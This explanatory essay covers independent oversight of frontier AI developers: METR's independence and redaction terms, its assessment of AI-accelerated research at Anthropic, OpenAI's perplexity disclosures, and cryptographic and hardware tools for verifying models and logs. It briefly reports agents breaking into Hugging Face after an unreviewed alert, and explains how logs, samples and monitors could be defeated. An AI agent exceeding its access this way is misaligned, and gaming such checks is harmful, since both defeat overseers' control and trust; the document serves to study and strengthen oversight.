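METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR also says it has taken no funding from AI companies. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Most of its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million raised in the previous six months, enough for METR to withstand losing the goodwill of any one donor.

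Donations also create conflicts of interest. People who fund research on catastrophic AI risks probably already think those risks are serious, so an assessor that relies on their donations might find it easier to publish alarming results than reassuring ones. Donors may also own shares in AI companies. Neither possibility shows that METR's findings are biased, but a sceptical reader could reasonably ask about both. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

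AI companies also give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR could probably buy some of this with donations. But only the company that built an unreleased model can provide access to it, so METR's dependence on access is harder to remove than any dependence on money. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this privileged access know "that it comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

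Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Equity is likely to be a problem because the people best qualified to assess AI companies have often worked for them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. A researcher who leaves a company to join an assessor could therefore lose money by publishing a damaging report. An assessor who hopes to work for the company later has a similar incentive, and may not have told anyone about that hope. Banning assessors from taking such jobs for a year or two would help, but it would also make assessment work less attractive to people with many other offers.

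Assessors' staff can also have divided loyalties within their own organisation. METR studies several competing companies and has other projects with Anthropic. METR researchers on those projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets more than METR's independence, because METR's managers may still worry that a harsh report from one team will cause problems for the other.

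### Who decides what appears

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic disputes that the sources' account describes all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

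The terms for METR at Anthropic, announced a week later, are fairly strong. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Assessors in the middle tier can also publish without approval and challenge redactions.

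Anthropic had to choose the categories before it knew what METR would find, so it could not tailor them to the findings. A right to remove anything "confidential" is much broader, since almost everything inside an AI company is confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which lets the company block a finding without disputing it.

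OpenAI's terms with Apollo fall between these two. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and no log covered that period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI agreed, readers could hold the company to account for the statement, which is better than having an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain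 how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report that the monitor was off.

The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that only its staff know, such as why someone ignored an alert. Reporting the refusal helps, because readers would know that OpenAI had been asked to confirm something and hadn't, though they couldn't tell whether the engineer was right.

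An assessor who sees the full text can also judge redactions on readers' behalf. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. It reviewed Anthropic's redactions again for the report on Claude Opus 4.6, this time against four criteria (METR, 2026). These reviews are useful, but METR's independence matters more because readers have to trust its judgement about text they can't see.

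Formal rights don't remove every pressure on an assessor. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, and the researchers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had good reason to worry, since no law obliged OpenAI to invite them. Other assessors in the same position may make similar compromises without disclosing them.

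On 14 October, METR proposed principles that would address some of these problems. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The interviews need to be private because employees are less likely to criticise a manager if someone from the company is listening. This conflicts with a measure that companies have discussed to prevent leaks, in which employees would observe embedded assessors as they work. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have asked for similar conditions and protection from retaliation in a public letter.

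### Remedies and their costs

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish its assessor by hiring someone else.

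Competitors could run into antitrust law by pooling money in the fund, and someone would have to choose the people who run it. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could still threaten to stop paying, although one company would find it harder to do this alone. The fund also wouldn't control access, so it could send a well-paid, independent assessor to a company that gave them very little to look at.

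Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the same routine measurements. Few organisations can examine a frontier model's training, and their expertise differs. A biosecurity specialist, for example, can't easily take over an investigation of whether training rewarded deception. For now, an outside body could more practically choose the assessor from a shortlist in each specialty and let the company object for stated reasons, such as the assessor's work for a rival. Companies would still have to give assessors they hadn't chosen access to some of their most sensitive systems, and might respond by limiting what those assessors could see.

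Accreditation would set minimum standards for assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. This would exclude incompetent assessors, but a newcomer can build a record at frontier companies only if those companies let it in. Accrediting assessors too early might also commit them to methods that soon become obsolete. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company, although this would replace people just as they have learned how the company works.

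Gujarat's experience is a reason not to expect too much from accreditation and rotation. Its old system had both, along with the threat of decertification, and auditors still filed false reports. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package support one another. Repeat visits do little if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get hired, and random assignment won't help much unless the fee covers the work. Honest audits also cost more, and the experiment's flat fee was nearly twice what the other plants paid.

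The repeat visits needed someone to check the auditors. American financial auditing has had a body for this since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The body is a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress didn't require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator spoke in favour of it.

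An overseer of AI assessors could rerun a random fifth of their tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. The company would have to keep the relevant checkpoints and logs so that the overseer could examine the same evidence. More people would have access to secrets, and the overseer would compete with assessors for the same few experts. Rerunning tests would still be worth trying, first on narrow factual claims, because two teams that read the same records should reach the same answer, and a disagreement would be easy to investigate.

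### Internal audit

Many large companies also have an internal audit department that checks whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. Ideally, the auditors report to the board of directors, so the managers whose work they examine can't suppress their findings. An AI company's internal auditors could check whether its monitors cover every training run or whether staff follow the rules for pausing a dangerous job.

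This would help directors considerably, because they are supposed to supervise the company's executives but rely on those executives for much of their information. Internal auditors can give the board a separate account with little risk of exposing trade secrets, and the board can order changes or replace an executive. For example, if OpenAI's internal auditors had promptly reviewed the alert of 27 June, they might have warned the board before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

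Internal audit would help the public much less than it helps a company's directors, because people outside the company may doubt the directors as well as the managers. The company employs the auditors, pays them, approves their plans and normally keeps their reports private. An announcement that internal audit found no serious problems is therefore still a self-report. Internal audit can help the public indirectly if an outside assessor has access to its reports. The assessor can learn which weaknesses the company already knew about, check whether managers fixed them, and compare the findings with what the company told everyone else.

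## Publishing the evidence or only the verdict: METR's assessment of Anthropic

An assessor who has read a company's internal records can publish enough of them for readers to weigh the evidence themselves, or can publish only a verdict, which readers will believe as far as they trust the assessor. Suppose an assessor concludes that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. If the report gives each model's date and score, a statistician can leave out one unusual model and see whether the conclusion still holds. Without those figures, the statistician has to rely on the assessor's track record.

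A verdict is also hard to combine with other evidence. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude could do most of the task itself, under human oversight, in 26% of the company's AI research and development work. If an assessor then reports that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a reader may treat this as separate evidence. But if the assessor relied mainly on the same automation figures, the reader has counted them twice.

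Few people can interpret records of a training run, so most will depend on somebody else's verdict even when the evidence is published. Publishing it still helps them, because many specialists can then look for mistakes and the public doesn't have to rely on a single organisation. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on the pace of research at Anthropic contains some evidence that specialists can weigh, but consists largely of verdicts.

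### What METR examined

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. A large speed-up could cause dangerous capabilities to appear suddenly and would leave less time to test each model before it helped build the next one.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data included:

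- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of improvements in training methods and in the use of chips and data
- the computing power that went into different kinds of training
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- the amount of code staff produced and the company's spending on running AI agents

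METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics fixed in advance, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected and analyzed data, and gave feedback. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more about measuring this acceleration, so it would have been foolish not to use them, but METR therefore learned to interpret the data partly from employees of the company it was assessing.

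The result depended on the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR's data covered three recent ones, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

### How METR arrived at "around twice"

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

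The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of recent work would be worth between 18 months and almost three years of earlier work.

The estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because the two calculations include different models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend because their scores keep rising at the faster pace.

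The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate would have been 13 points a year instead of 10, the recent rate of 19 would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.5. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to check. But METR says the estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the models' practical effects have sometimes grown faster than the index.

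This kind of confidence interval mostly reflects scatter in the scores and doesn't cover doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR therefore gives a separate overall judgement that Anthropic is "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It says it "would not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Later accounts tend to make this sound more exact. Mowshowitz calls the range a confidence interval, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the range in which the true speed-up could lie. METR's wording is looser and allows for values outside the range.

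METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it has lasted.

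Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

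### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed.

METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that table and other explanations in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Some of the descriptions are vague because a clear description would have given away the secret. The balance between evidence and verdict differs a good deal from one finding to another:

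| Finding | What readers can weigh | What they take from METR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Index scores over time, including internal models | That the unpublished evidence fits this estimate |
| AI causes about 80% of the speed-up | Summaries of interviews and staff polls | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
| Nothing METR saw is likely to halt progress within 12 months | METR's statement that it isn't confident of this | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |
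| Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration | The public version of that report | The private version, and the size of the understatement |

Outsiders can't confirm even the evidence in the top row. They can redraw the line through the scores, but they can't test Model 4 to check its score.

The redactions weaken the bottleneck finding most. A bottleneck is anything that could hold up progress however fast the rest of the work goes, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. An outside specialist might have noticed a constraint that METR missed or dismissed too quickly, but the redactions leave nothing to examine.

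Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. This may be right, as METR had no obvious reason to call weak evidence informative. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Because competent people could disagree about the evidence even if it was informative, it would have been especially useful for more people to see it.

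METR concedes that the report is not transparent about its evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, METR could say that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report explicitly noted.

There are still reasons to give METR's verdict weight. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, but most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the data. A verdict that contradicts what the assessor expected is usually better evidence than one that confirms it. The team also disclosed its remaining disagreements, which an assessor trying only to impress would probably have left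 out.

A doubled pace of research may well appeal to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so any embarrassment to the company adds little to the verdict's credibility. The finding that Anthropic's own risk report had understated the acceleration looks less like advertising.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published that risk report on 14 August. It covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to a commentary on the blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its models had come to get nearly everything right on its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer show how much better the next model was.

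According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy, as Rodriguez describes it, sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

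METR published a separate review of this part of the risk report on the same day as its larger assessment. After reading the public and private versions, along with other non-public data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates.

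So readers know which way the public report was wrong but not by how much. If Anthropic's account suggested a factor of 1.4 and the truth was 1.6, the report was too cautious but its main claim was correct. If the truth was 2.2, the company had already crossed its own threshold and told the public that it hadn't. Readers could have told these cases apart if METR had published a single number.

METR's October estimate of "around twice" doesn't settle the matter, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's past pace, whereas Anthropic's claim compared its pace with what it would be without AI. If the historical pace was 1, the October pace was 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2, so AI was making the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives an AI speedup of about 1.2 times if the overall acceleration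 is 1.3 times, and about 2.1 times if it is 3 times.

These figures are probably a little low as a test of Anthropic's claim, since its staff were already using some AI in the earlier period. Still, they fall on both sides of the threshold, which suggests that two honest people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", based on her reading of the report and the policy. There would be less room for disagreement if the threshold's wording specified the comparison.

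METR's review of the February risk report was easier for outsiders to use. METR said the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. These objections don't depend on confidential information, so anyone who knows about surveys can judge whether they are sound. The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR didn't assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

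An outside review of the August report wasn't guaranteed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, could have requested one but had not. To its credit, Anthropic had separately shown METR its private evidence, which is how the public learned of the understatement.

### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

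Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that METR had complete independence in reaching them. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details of what was driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

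The roadmap argument is serious. If a training method had doubled Anthropic's progress, describing it in a safety report could lead five other companies to adopt it within months. People who think AI development is already too fast have more reason than most to want that information kept private.

But the argument only applies to facts that a rival could act on. The data METR saw varies a good deal in how useful it would be to a rival, and some of it could be published in less detail. The assessments below are rough, and Anthropic knows better than outsiders what its rivals lack.

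| Data METR saw | Likely use to a rival | A coarser version |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from better training methods | High, if it identifies which methods worked | One combined yearly rate, relative to 2024 |
| Computing power by kind of training | High, because it shows where to invest | Growth of the total since a fixed quarter |
| Advances credited to particular staff | High, because it lists people to recruit | Growth in headcount |
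| Forecasts for a future model | Moderate, because rivals can plan around it | The forecast and the actual result, after release |
| Staff surveys | Low | The questions, number of replies and spread of answers |
| Code output and spending on agents | Low to moderate | Change since a fixed date |

A few rough figures would let readers test the 80% estimate without learning any of the company's methods. If hiring and data spending had grown at their usual rates through 2026, AI would plausibly explain most of the acceleration, but if both had suddenly doubled, 80% would seem too high.

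Anthropic has already published coarse figures on closely related subjects. In September it disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. It also said that its online monitor had analysed more than one billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000 of them. It estimated that about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week in July went to safety work. None of these figures would help a rival train a better model.

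Rivals may also have learned more from METR's published conclusions than they would from some of the missing details. They know that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and that it probably came mostly from using AI in research. A rival with capable models of its own could act on that without details such as how many employees answered a survey.

McCandlish's defence is therefore convincing for training methods, individual staff and unreleased designs, but weak for totals, trends and survey details. His other reason, commercial sensitivity, is too broad to explain why any particular fact had to be left out. Anthropic says it is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks. McCandlish also promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. This would be a self-report,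 but METR has seen much of the underlying data and could say whether the account was fair.

Facts too sensitive to publish could still be shared with more than one reader. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says that legislators should want to see the full report. A second research team could also be given the same access as METR. If both teams reached the same figure separately, the public would have more reason to believe it than if it came from METR alone, although any errors in the data Anthropic supplied would affect both teams.

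### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November, OpenAI published measurements of its own progress without an outside assessor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a measure called perplexity. Companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

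Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. A model that always narrowed the possibilities to ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

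OpenAI reports the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The values of −ln *p* are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, which average 1.00. The perplexity is e to the power of 1.00, or about 2.7, so the model did about as well as if it had been choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time.

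The last two columns of this table follow from the log-perplexities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

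The differences look small, but they correspond to large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

Outsiders began analysing the numbers at once, which they couldn't do with most of METR's evidence. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. Pretraining then began improving again with GPT-5.3.

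Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions a possible cause. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the published scores may not correct for the change. For example, if the old tokenizer cut a passage into 300 tokens and a model scored 0.90 on each, its total would be 270. If the new tokenizer cut the same passage into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicted the passage equally well would score 1.00 per token, which is a worse score. The apparent standstill after GPT-4 could therefore hide some real improvement.

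OpenAI itself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and it misses improvements outside pretraining, including reasoning. Companies also use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because real text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would halve the remaining distance. If it is 0.30, the same move would cover only about a sixth of it.

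Pachocki also attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. METR estimated a much larger role for AI at Anthropic. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different companies and OpenAI's figure covers only pretraining. But METR had at least examined internal data before reaching its estimate, while outsiders have only OpenAI's word for what caused its curve.

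They also have only OpenAI's word for the scores. The test text is a fixed portion of the company's private code that it says it kept out of training. To confirm that a model scores 0.76, someone would need both the model and the test text. They would also have to check that neither the text nor close copies of it were in the training data, because a model that has already seen a passage will predict it too well. They would also need to know how much of the code OpenAI's own models wrote, since later models might predict that code unusually well.

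HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested one of its own models, MAI-2 Base, on the same text and got a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is good evidence that another company can use the measure, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing the figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" OpenAI did publish a longer series of raw numbers than Anthropic, even though it acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. But the figures show how strong OpenAI's models are, not how it made them, so its decision to publish doesn't refute McCandlish's argument about roadmaps. Anthropic also let METR examine far more than OpenAI showed anyone in this release.

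OpenAI has no obvious reason to falsify these scores now, but it could have one if other companies accept Pachocki's main proposal. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes any other developer agreeing to this. If the limit were 0.70, a company whose newest model had reached 0.69 would have to stop or falsely report a score such as 0.71. Readers couldn't detect the lie by analysing the reported score, so the limit would work only if someone outside the company could measure the model.

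## Technical proofs about models, logs and computing power

An outsider who measures a model's perplexity needs to know that the file they were given is the model the company is training. Every finding about an internal model depends on the same kind of check. If an assessor tests a model in September and reports that it didn't sabotage any code, the report helps in October only if the company's staff are still using that model. Checking that the tested model is the one in internal use takes several technical tools, and some of them barely exist yet.

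### Commitments and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a value 64 characters long. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody has found two files with the same value. A company that publishes the hash of a checkpoint makes a cryptographic commitment, because it can't later pass off a different file as the original. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. An assessor who later receives the file hashes it again and compares the two values. Hashing a two-terabyte checkpoint at a gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes.

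The hash of a short file can reveal its contents. If a log entry can only record that a monitor was "on" or "off", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and showing that number only to the assessor.

To commit to a whole log, the company hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. A log with about a million entries needs 20 rounds. The company can prove that a particular entry is in the log by supplying 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, without showing any other entry. A similarly short proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so the company has only added entries and hasn't edited old ones. Web browsers already rely on public append-only logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

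If OpenAI had published the root of its security alerts every day in June 2026, METR and Redwood could have confirmed in August that nobody had edited the alert of 27 June. The public would still not have heard about the alert, because the root reveals nothing about the entries. METR could also publish the hash of its full report on Anthropic. A congressional committee that obtained the report could then check that it was the version METR wrote.

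A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but the record may have been false from the start. If a faulty monitor recorded "no alerts" during a break-in, the log will preserve that mistake. A root published on 1 October shows only that the entries existed by then, so staff could have written all of September's entries on the last day of the month. Publishing a root every hour would leave them much less time to backdate entries. A company could also keep two logs and give the assessor the root of one and the regulator the root of the other. The assessor and regulator would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

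These methods are well understood and require few resources, but AI companies don't appear to routinely publish cryptographic commitments to their internal checkpoints and logs.

### Choosing which log entries to check

Once the company has committed to a log, an assessor can pick segments at random and compare them with other records. If a fraction *f* of the segments are false and the assessor checks *n* segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

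| Share of segments that are false | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Chance of finding one in 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |
| None, but the company never logged one cluster | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is the problem of completeness again. More checks can't help with a cluster that isn't in the log.

The other rows assume that the assessor recognises a false segment on seeing it, and that the company couldn't predict which segments the assessor would pick. The company therefore has to commit to the log before the assessor chooses. Some schemes select the segments using the log's own hash instead of a live assessor. This lets a dishonest company change an unimportant byte to get a new selection, and repeat this in private until the selection misses every false segment. With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, each attempt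 succeeds about 5% of the time, so the company would need about 20 attempts on average.

Designers can defend against repeated attempts to cheat by using larger samples. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking a sample of the calculations behind a model's reply, and allows for a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the calculations are false, each check has a one-in-two chance of missing the fraud. With 105 checks, an attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹. If an assessor supplies the random numbers after the company has committed to its calculations, the company gets only one attempt, and a far smaller sample is enough.

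### Hardware attestation and confidential computing

A commitment identifies a file but doesn't show which file a server has loaded. Hardware attestation can show this. As the server starts, a secure chip hashes the server's firmware and software and signs the hashes with a secret key that software can't extract. Someone outside then checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected. In confidential computing, the program also runs inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an encrypted and isolated part of the machine that the operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter.

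Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other:

1. The enclave starts from public software and produces an attested encryption key.
2. The developer uses the key to send in the model's weights, and the auditor uses it to send in the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and calculates a score.
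4. It signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the next model to answer them. A second enclave can later serve the model to users. It loads only weights whose hash matches the log, and it can sign each reply to show that the tested model produced it. This is very close to the claim about the September model.

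The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. (The figure of 21.7 in their introduction matches the gap between a GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave.) They expect an overhead as small as five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

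The model also had to be compressed to fit, with each weight stored in 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, though a difference in context size explains some of the gap. The enclave can prove that one file is the compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike. If staff use the full model, a test of the compressed one therefore doesn't show how the model they use behaves.

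Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chipmaker and how it handles its keys. They also have to assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop held that May, warns that current systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. These attacks are a greater concern for internal models than in the usual uses of confidential computing, where customers want protection from a cloud provider's software and staff. An AI company often controls the building where its models run and could have years to tamper with the machines.

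Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of the systems could leak the model's weights, so a company would have to accept a higher risk of theft to make its results more credible.

Hardware attestation is nonetheless the most developed method for showing what a server runs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that a company can already use it to show an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using similar tools to protect model weights and users' data. These tools are harder to use with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes and must be spread over many chips. FAR.AI's summary describes current confidential computing as generally impractical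 for such models at scale.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without anyone having to trust a chipmaker or see the weights. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a company multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims the answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker can pick two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiply the second matrix by them, which gives 17 and 23. Multiplying the first matrix by 17 and 23 gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 gives 63 and 145, so the claim is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 125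 billion multiplications and this check takes 75 million.

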